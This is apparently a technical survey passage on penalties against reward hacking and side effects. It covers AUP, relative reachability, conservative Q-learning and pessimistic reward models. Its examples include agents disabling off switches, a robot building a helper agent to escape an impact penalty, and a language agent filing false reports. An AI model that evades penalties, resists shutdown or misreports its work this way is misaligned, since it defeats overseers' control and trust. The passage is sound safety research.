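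The main experiments limited the size of each update but did not penalize distance from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues added this penalty in a smaller experiment, in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. The penalty was light, since even choosing one sequence every time would have incurred a penalty of only 0.04 × ln 24, or 0.13, compared with a standard deviation of one for the rewards after GRPO rescaled them. Luo and colleagues did not test other coefficients.

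Robometer's published training recipe has a related flaw. It ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this test, compared with 73% of real successes. A robot could therefore open the wrong drawer with ordinary movements and have the task marked complete. Training with the recipe increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points and successes by 5.7.

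A motion prior with the usual inputs probably wouldn't help, because the robot's movements look normal and the discriminator receives no information about the drawers. A state-space penalty might work if its inputs included the drawer positions and its reference came from successful demonstrations, but Luo and colleagues did not test one.

They repaired the reward instead. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, rendered the camera frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then got no credit. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects.

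Designers can also check for the problem before training by running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes and seeing whether wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies, and its predictions were correct in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of such failures rose from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements where the check predicted no such problem, the rate fell to zero.

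## Penalizing changes in what can still be achieved: attainable utility

A factory robot with a badly specified reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair the equipment. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as an iterative process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and then fix the reward. This works only if the agent can still do well under the corrected reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

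Designers don't know in advance what the corrected reward will be, so they can't directly protect the agent's ability to pursue it. But damage tends to affect many goals at once, and AUP relies on this. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs something it could have made. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the right one too.

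### Computing the penalty

The gridworld version of AUP has six steps.

1. Designers choose a set of auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. Turner and colleagues generated theirs by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1.
2. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could still get on that goal after taking action a in state s.
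3. It compares this value with Qᵢ(s, wait), the best return it could still get after doing nothing for one step.
4. It adds up the absolute differences over all the auxiliary rewards.
5. It divides the sum by the total of the values after waiting, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.
6. It multiplies the result by the coefficient and subtracts it from the proxy reward.

The scaled penalty is therefore

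penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

The agent can learn all these values at once. After each step, it moves its value estimate for every auxiliary reward towards the reward this step would have earned plus the discounted value of the best next action. It does the same for the penalized reward, and Turner and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, only one of which needs a certain box. If the agent waits, its best returns on the two goals are 10 and 8. If it pushes the box into a corner, they are 4 and 8. The penalty is the total difference, 6, divided by the sum of the values after waiting, 18, which is about 0.33. A longer route avoids cornering the box but earns 0.2 less proxy reward. If that route leaves both values unchanged, it is the better choice at a coefficient of 1, because the shortcut's penalty of 0.33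 exceeds the 0.2 it adds in reward. Below a coefficient of 0.6, the shortcut scores higher.

The right coefficient also depends on the units of the proxy reward. In the box gridworld of Leike and colleagues, the shortcut earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while the detour earns 43 of each, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). Because the detour earns two fewer visible points, the coefficient would have to exceed 6 to make it worthwhile if the penalty for the corner were again 0.33.

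Because the differences are absolute, the penalty also applies when the agent becomes better at the auxiliary goals. Designers rarely object to a more capable agent, but penalizing gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so if waiting leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises nearly every auxiliary value. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

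### Counting states instead of goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options by the states an agent can still reach. If the shortest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. At 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. The relative reachability penalty is

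(1/number of states) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

The baseline is the state used for comparison. The sum runs over all states, and the maximum means that only losses count.

An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails in the box gridworld, where even the careful route is strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Suppose there are 100 states, and pushing the box into the corner makes 60 of them unreachable, while the careful route makes 10 unreachable. Without discounting, the unreachability penalty is 1 for either route, while the relative reachability penalty is 0.6 for the corner and 0.1 for the careful route.

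Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary reward for each state and penalizes only losses. Computing relative reachability exactly in a world of a thousand states requires a value for each of a million pairs of states, while AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact version is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states.

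### What to compare with

Both penalties need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices creates a problem of its own.

| Baseline | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent interferes with changes that others cause |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
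| Inaction at each step | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Delayed effects cost almost nothing |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to illustrate interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so the meal counts as a loss compared with the starting state. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with sushi.

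Measuring from inaction solves this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

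When the baseline is inaction at each step, as in the AUP formula above, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to put it back. But this baseline can miss delayed damage that the agent causes. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact and the agent could still retrieve it, so the action brings little or no penalty. When the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken whether the agent acted or waited at that step, so there is no penalty then either.

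Turner and colleagues give an example with an off switch. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an auxiliary value of 250. Waiting gives 249, since the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling the switch prevents shutdown altogether, but the scaled penalty for it is 1/249, or about 0.004.

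The remedy is to look further ahead. The agent uses a world model to predict what would happen if it took the action and then waited for several steps, and if it waited throughout. The agent is still running in the first prediction but has shut down in the second, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps, which also includes effects that a fixed cut-off would miss.

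Even with looking ahead, the penalty depends on what counts as "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

### Results in gridworlds

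Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. The agent could push a box into a corner on its way to the goal, bump into a person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or block a pallet that it should have let through to a person. Completing the task earned 1 point, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. The main settings were 30 random auxiliary rewards and a coefficient of 0.67.

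| Agent | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction at each step, looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
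| AUP, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The failures match the problems described above. An agent with no penalty left the pallet alone, while an agent penalized for change from the starting state went out of its way to stop it, so a badly chosen baseline can cause harm that would not otherwise occur.

The last row does not fairly compare reachability with attainable utility, because relative reachability used inaction from the start as its baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this. With inaction at each step as the baseline, both measures did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, both led the agent to take the sushi off the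 belt. Unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues also found that relative reachability avoided offsetting in the vase world, even when measured from inaction, if it ignored how long a state takes to reach. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalize it, and the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

Turner and colleagues report that AUP with the starting state as baseline let the agent disable the off switch unless the coefficient exceeded 1, but Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with that baseline prevented this. The way Krakovna and colleagues chose coefficients may explain the difference. For each penalty and world, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Their results therefore show each penalty at its best, and designers without access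 to the true reward could not choose coefficients this way.

Turner and colleagues also found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the box, which supports the idea that damage affects many goals at once. A low discount factor made the auxiliary values depend on the agent's immediate surroundings, so merely moving incurred a large penalty. A penalty coefficient above 1 stopped the agent from ever finishing the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. This made the scaled penalty exactly 1, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 minus the coefficient.

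### SafeLife

Each of these gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. No cells come to life or die right next to the agent, so it can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching.

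The proxy reward measures progress on a task, such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, but does not count the green cells that the designers want to preserve. A hidden side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 to this score.

A random reward for each of billions of states would be far too hard to learn, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary reward from the agent's observations. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each observation into one number, from which a second network could roughly reconstruct the observation. That number became the auxiliary reward, though it wasn't chosen for any relevance to green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize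 it, then trained on the penalized task reward for another 3.9 million steps while the coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells at risk | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalized reward | 39% |
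| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The first and third results are strong, and the others are modest. The researchers had tuned the settings only on the first task, which may have helped AUP there. They also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In the red-cell task and the one with more green cells, the agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP but earned less task reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no task reward, because it was penalized for changes it had not caused.

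A single auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues because more auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the best achievable return for a wide range of goals, so almost any single auxiliary reward is enough to detect the damage. This could explain why one reward is enough, but not why more are worse. Raising the final coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving.

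### Later versions of the idea

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep part of the method and change the rest. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures side effects by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalized for waiting or penalized twice for one action. But it penalizes only negative effects. In the gridworlds, an agent penalized only for losses still disabled the off switch.

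*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to an action's harm rate relative to a reference action, which designers can specify or take from an existing policy. The reference need not be inaction. This suits medicine, where leaving a patient untreated may be the worst choice. For an early-stage patient, surgery could instead be compared with a less invasive treatment. Unlike AUP, the method needs a measure of the outcome that matters.

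A third change removes the trade-off between penalty and task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, computes an AUP penalty from the agent's beliefs about a world it only partly observes, and ranks that penalty above the ordinary task reward. The agent considers the task only when choosing among actions that do equally well on everything ranked higher, so no amount of task reward can outweigh the penalty. Waiting has no penalty under the original formula, so this ranking favours waiting unless a rule ranked above the penalty requires action.

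Weighting any penalty too heavily can have this result. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties for breaking checkable rules, calls it the inaction trap. When training used these penalties with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language agents. In a text-based adventure game, the penalty reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while reward stayed about the same (55.5 compared with 54.0).

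Other safeguards for language agents work outside training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also cites a finding that leading agents repeated an action that changes outside data, such as saving a record, in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the result of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

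### Hacks that leave the agent's abilities intact

AUP protects against lasting damage, but many reward hacks cause none. Turner and colleagues prove a bound that implies a small penalty for actions the agent can easily undo. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, each auxiliary value differs between them by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of its largest possible value. With a discount factor of 0.996, this limit is 0.4% for one step and 3.9% for ten.

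In the tomato garden, the robot walks to the sprinkler in a few reversible steps, each with a small penalty. Once it arrives, standing still is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero for as long as it stays. The plants dry out in the meantime, which may lower some auxiliary values, but the penalty doesn't count this loss because the plants would also dry out if the robot did nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the simulated car that parks on a highway on-ramp to keep traffic moving. If doing nothing means staying put, parking matches the baseline and incurs no penalty. In the insulin simulator, one policy saves money by giving too little insulin. This is closer to giving none than a proper dose is, so a penalty measured from inaction might even encourage it.

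A language agent that writes a false report could also escape the penalty. Suppose it claims to have checked accounts it never opened, and nobody acts on the claim. The agent can still open the accounts or correct the report, so its abilities are unchanged. The penalty could be large if the report led someone to delete the accounts, but only if the agent's model predicted the deletion and some auxiliary reward depended on the accounts.

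These are inferences from the formula. None of the gridworld or SafeLife experiments described here included a hack of this kind.

AUP can also miss harm to other people because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the options it protects are the agent's own. For example, a delivery robot that parks across a wheelchair ramp takes away someone else's option but keeps all of its own. In the gridworlds, the auxiliary rewards gave random values to whole states, including whether the person was still there, so bumping into the person affected those rewards. Auxiliary rewards that depended only on the robot's position would have given much less protection.

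### Building another agent to avoid the penalty

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has raised a different objection, which concerns agents that can build other agents. AUP measures what the original agent could achieve, so an agent it builds can do things that the original would be penalized for.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button, which the robot could reach in eight moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of this reward is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. The robot builds a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to help or hinder the first just enough to keep that value at 0.92 if the first ever heads for the red button. Otherwise, the second robot may do whatever helps get the blue button pressed.

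Building the second robot never changes the auxiliary value, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which is also not penalized when the baseline is inaction at each step. The second robot can gain any amount of power because the penalty never applies to its actions.

Looking ahead doesn't necessarily help, since the program can make the second robot behave well in exactly the situations that the penalty considers. Measuring from inaction since the start is harder to evade. The first robot's abilities must then stay close to what they would have been if it had never acted, and the second robot must maintain them. Armstrong concluded that with this baseline the trick mostly defeats AUP but does not defeat relative reachability. AUP is meant to limit the agent's power, but the second robot can acquire that power instead. Relative reachability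 is meant to keep states within reach, so the first robot must remain able to reach them.

One reply is that building the helper might itself incur a penalty in practice. If building helpers is the best way to pursue most goals, then using the available parts to build one particular helper changes how well the agent could pursue the others, and the penalty may rule it out. The objection depends on whether the agent can find a design that leaves every auxiliary value nearly unchanged, which becomes harder as the number of auxiliary rewards grows. Armstrong expects a capable agent to find one, and points out that the trick only has to reduce the penalty.

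Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, replied by proposing to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary goal and to penalize only increases in the agent's ability to obtain it. A helper that held this ability constant would also stop the agent from getting better at its task, so the agent would have less reason to build one. The agent could still get around this by timing the construction so that building and waiting always looked equally good. Turner agreed with Armstrong that the underlying problem is an agent's ability to change what the penalty measures by restricting its own future actions.

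Victoria Krakovna objected that this version gives up the main benefit of AUP, because a proxy reward that omits something important is a poor guide to what needs protecting. She imagined an AI system rewarded for designing viruses in a laboratory. The revised version would penalize the system for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape, because that doesn't. She also noted that this version had been tested only in the off-switch gridworld.

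In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. The gridworld agents could only move, push things and wait, so they could not build a helper. A language agent that can run code can build one by starting a program, and then do nothing while the program works. If the penalty covers only one step ahead, it will miss most of what the program goes on to do.

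## Penalizing values the data does not support: conservative offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. A hospital can't let a half-trained agent experiment on patients, for example, but it may have years of treatment records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls the policy that produced such records the behaviour policy. Conservative methods use it as a reference only indirectly, by lowering the estimated value of actions it rarely took.

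### Why untested actions look valuable

Many offline methods estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. They fit each estimate to a target:

target = reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

The reward and the next state come from the recorded data, but the policy being trained chooses the next action and may pick one that was never tried in that state. Errors then build up in three steps.

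1. The policy picks an untested action whose value the network has overestimated.
2. The overestimate enters the target for the step before, which raises that estimate too.
3. Training corrects estimates only for recorded actions, so nothing brings the original guess down.

Suppose ten untested actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 on average. If an overestimate of that size is added at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total error approaches about 150.

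### How conservative Q-learning changes the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the loss that the value network minimizes:

α × (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

Here α is the coefficient, and μ is a distribution over actions that determines which actions are penalized. The first average pushes down the values of actions that are likely under μ, the second pushes up the values of actions in the recordings, and the squared term keeps every estimate near its target. Designers usually choose a μ that gives more probability to the actions with the highest current estimates, since those are the most likely to be too high.

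If the method stores a separate value for every state and action, the minimum has a simple form. Write π₀(a) for the share of the recordings in which the behaviour policy took action a in the given state. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(a) = target − α × [μ(a)/π₀(a) − 1]

In an example task with one step and two actions, action A makes up 99% of the recordings and has a value of 1. Action B makes up 1%, and its few trials happened to go well, so its estimated value is 5 although its real value is 0. An agent that relies on these estimates picks B. We now set α to 0.05 and apply the whole penalty to B.

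| Action | Share of recordings | Estimate before | Change | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 | −0.05 × (0/0.99 − 1) = +0.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 1% | 5 | −0.05 × (1/0.01 − 1) = −4.95 | 0.05 |

The agent now picks A. The main practical version of CQL spreads μ over all actions in proportion to the exponential of their current estimates, instead of putting the whole penalty on one action, so the penalty on B weakens as B's estimate falls. With the same α, B would settle at about 1.72 and A at 1.03, and the agent would still pick B. It would pick A only if α were above about 0.08.

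### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under several conditions and with a suitable coefficient, the value CQL computes for a policy is very likely to be no higher than the policy's actual value.

- The penalty must fall on the policy's own choices, so μ has to equal the policy.
- α must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The required α shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so four times as much data halves it.
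- At every recorded state, each action must have some chance of appearing in the data.
- The bound applies to the policy's average value in a recorded state. It does not apply to each action separately, and in the example A ends up above its recorded value.

If the loss contains only the push-down term, the bound holds for every action, but the estimates are much lower than necessary. Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to some kinds of neural network and leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks to future work.

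They also measured the bound on recordings of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The recordings come from D4RL, a collection of datasets for testing offline methods. The table shows each trained policy's predicted value minus the return it earned, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Recordings | CQL | CQL, push down only | Lowest of 20 value networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |
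| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |

BEAR, an earlier method, keeps the policy near the recorded actions but does not lower any values. On recordings of an expert, its value estimates were higher for the best of several random actions than for the expert's own, and the gap grew until the trained policy got worse. CQL's estimates were mostly higher for the expert's actions.

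### When the recorded reward is wrong

Now suppose action A is a hack. Its recorded reward is 1 because a faulty sensor reports success, but its true reward is −1. Action B really is worth 5, but the behaviour policy seldom tried it. The recordings are the same as before, so CQL again estimates 1.05 for A and 0.05 for B. The agent chooses the hack, although it would have chosen B without the penalty.

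With the penalty applied to B, A ranks above B whenever α is above 0.04. That ranking is correct if B's value was overestimated by chance, and wrong if A's recorded reward is false. The recordings look the same in both cases, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to set α above or below 0.04.

More data fixes the lucky error by bringing B's estimate closer to its actual value, but it doesn't fix the false reading, which appears in every recording of A. If the hack had both the highest recorded reward and most of the data, no coefficient would rank the honest action first.

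Kumar and colleagues prove a second guarantee, which limits how far the trained policy's return can fall below the behaviour policy's. This does not rule out reward hacking in the strict sense, although that definition also compares a trained policy with a reference. Both returns in the guarantee are calculated from the recorded reward, so a policy can satisfy it while its true reward falls sharply.

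### The link to chi-squared divergence

When μ equals the policy π, the deduction averaged over the policy's own choices is

α × (Σ π(a) × [π(a)/π₀(a)] − 1)

The part in brackets is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's actions and the behaviour policy's. A policy that always picks B has a divergence of 1/0.01 − 1, or 99. Multiplying that by 0.05 gives the 4.95 that B lost in the example. A policy that picks A and B equally often has a divergence of 24.3 and loses 1.2. The behaviour policy loses nothing, because its divergence from itself is zero.

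In a task with many steps, each deduction also enters the targets of earlier steps, so the deductions accumulate. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest conservative value is the one that maximizes

return − α × E[χ²₀ + γχ²₁ + γ²χ²₂ + …]

where χ²ₜ is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the state at step t, and the average runs over the trained policy's runs. The return is the one the policy would earn in a world built from the recorded transitions. A method that starts by correcting value estimates thus turns out to be equivalent to an action-space penalty, with the behaviour policy as its reference.

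Action-space penalties can miss hacks that develop over many steps. CQL seems to share this weakness, though this is an inference from combining two papers. The return in Kumar and colleagues' objective is a discounted total without the factor (1 − γ). Multiplying the whole objective by that factor gives the normalized return minus α times the average divergence per step, a form covered by Theorem A.5 of Laidlaw and colleagues. So if there is enough data for the recorded environment to match the real one, CQL's objective can't rule out reward hacking in every environment.

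In the four-state environment used earlier to illustrate that theorem, the harmful policy leaves a good state with a probability of 2% per step, compared with 1% for the reference. The chi-squared divergence is 0.0101 in that state and 0.00084 on average, while the gain in proxy reward is 0.083. The harmful policy therefore still scores higher than the reference after the penalty unless α is close to 100. More data would not help, because the dataset already contains plenty of examples of both actions.

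The inference applies to exact solutions of the objective, but networks trained with CQL only approximate them. In control tasks, Kumar and colleagues also adjusted α automatically during training. The best policy under the objective never takes an action that is absent from the recordings, because such an action has an infinite divergence.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some offline agents behave well even when every reward in their data is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including CQL and a pessimistic method called ATAC.

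The hopper must move forward as fast as it can without falling. In recordings of a medium-quality policy, it scored 44.3 on a scale where an expert scores about 100, and a policy that copied the recordings scored 53.3. ATAC scored above 90 with each of the three wrong rewards, higher than its score with the true reward. Its agents stayed upright for more than 997 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings.

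Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded moments at which the robot fell. Falling then led to states the data did not cover, and a pessimistic method assumes the worst about such states, so the agent learned to stay in states from which the recordings continue. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. In the medium hopper recordings, the runs that lasted longest also earned the most true reward, so an agent that learned to keep going also learned to hop well.

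They prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward subject to staying within the data over the long run. They say a dataset has positive bias if every policy that solves this constrained problem well is also nearly optimal under the true reward. Errors in the recorded reward then do little harm. They identify several sources of positive bias.

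- Bad runs end early, as when a robot falls or a person steps in.
- An expert made all the recordings, so the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert.
- Successful runs end in a state that counts as lasting forever, while failed runs simply time out.

The third source mattered in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues tested 15 of them, with 110 recorded runs each, and marked the final state of successful runs. The way the runs ended therefore carried information about the task even when the reward labels were wrong. Without the marks, every run would have lasted 500 steps and the data would generally have had no such bias. With wrong rewards, ATAC generally matched or beat a policy that copied the recordings. CQL's results varied by task. With wrong rewards, it closed a drawer in 96% to 99% of trials, compared with 91% with the true reward, but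 it opened a door in at most 12% of trials, compared with 82% with the true reward.

### Where the effect fails

The next table compares scores across datasets. The second column of scores comes from training on the true reward after removing the falls, which separates the effect of removing them from the effect of the wrong rewards.

| Recordings and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
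|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium policy, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium policy, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, many policies, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, many policies, CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker, medium policy, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium policy, CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

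ATAC did much worse with wrong rewards when the recordings came from many policies. Such data offer many ways to keep going, some of them poor, and the agent needs a good reward to choose among them. More varied data, which researchers usually want, can therefore make an offline agent more vulnerable to a bad reward.

Falling never ends a run for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. All its recordings last 1,000 steps, so agents can't learn from them which actions make a run last longer. Most agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation.

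CQL's very low scores on the walker are weak evidence about how sensitive it is to wrong rewards, because it scored just as badly with the true reward once the falls were gone. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without end-of-run signals.

The strong results also depended on tuning. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for the degree of pessimism and kept the one with the best score under the true reward. Designers who had only the wrong reward could not choose the setting this way.

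The three wrong rewards also don't resemble a typical proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The negated reward has a correlation of −1, random labels have a correlation of about zero, and a constant reward has no defined correlation. The experiments show that pessimism can overcome a useless or reversed reward when the data are suitable, but they don't test a plausible reward with a loophole that appears in the recordings.

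More recent work has focused on making conservative methods less cautious. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step targets with targets that draw on several recorded steps. This brings the estimated values closer to those of the behaviour policy and reduces excessive pessimism. The method beat existing one-step methods on D4RL. However, higher D4RL scores are hard to interpret as evidence about rewards, because Li and colleagues found that algorithms can score well on some of its datasets with no reward information. They recommend also training each new algorithm on wrong rewards to find out how much of its performance comes from the data alone.

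### Thin data and wrong rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the resemblance between offline learning and their own approach superficial, because offline learning addresses a lack of data while their method addresses a misspecified reward. Pessimism corrects only for gaps in the data, so its effect on a hack depends on how often the hack appears there.

| Recordings of an option | Its recorded reward is right | Its recorded reward is too high |
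|---|---|---|
| Few | Pessimism guards against a lucky estimate but may block a good option | Pessimism discourages the hack, though only because it is rare |
| Many | The estimate is accurate and the deduction small | The deduction is small and the hack looks attractive |

The survival instinct could even favour a hack. A car parked on a highway on-ramp never crashes, and a robot standing in a sprinkler never has to leave. If recordings of such behaviour continue indefinitely while attempts at the intended task sometimes end early, staying within the data means hacking. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can conflict with what its users want, and then even a correct reward may not lead to good behaviour.

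Rare hacks are a problem for their theory too. Its constraint allows any option that appears in the data, however rarely, so an agent may routinely do something that happened only once in 10,000 recordings. CQL's chi-squared term would penalize this heavily if the hack were a single unusual action, but lightly if it were a long series of ordinary ones.

Designers who can recognize a hack can simply delete it from the recordings. Li and colleagues tried something similar on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which some behaviour counts as unsafe. They removed every unsafe step and trained ATAC on the rest, with no other safety measure. The agent stayed within the safety limit on nine of the datasets, one of them exactly at the limit. It did worst on four tasks that involve moving in circles, where its unsafe behaviour was about three to six times the limit. Deleting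 a hack does not correct the reward, but it removes the data from the region where the reward is wrong, and pessimism can then discourage the agent from going there.

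## Pessimistic reward scores for language models

A distance penalty discourages a language model from moving away from the reference even when the reward model scores the new responses correctly. An alternative is to lower the scores of responses unlike the reward model's training data. Training then doesn't favor those responses, and the policy can change in other ways without penalty. CQL lowers value estimates in a similar way for simulated robots. Several methods apply this idea to language models, although some also penalize distance.

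### Training a reward model against its own top picks

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds a step called PET between training the reward model and training the policy. PET uses best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. PET repeats three steps.

1. A supervised model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and the current reward model picks one.
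2. The training code compares the average score of these picks with the average score of the reference policy's responses.
3. It updates the reward model to shrink the difference, while keeping its predictions of human preferences accurate.

The quantity to minimize is

(average score of the picks − average score of the reference's responses) + β × prediction error on the preference data

A larger β means less pessimism, and the experiments used β = 10. Suppose a garbled summary scores 9 only because the preference data contain nothing like it. Lowering its score to 3 shrinks the first part and leaves the prediction error unchanged, so PET lowers the score. Lowering the score of a kind of summary that people often chose would increase the prediction error.

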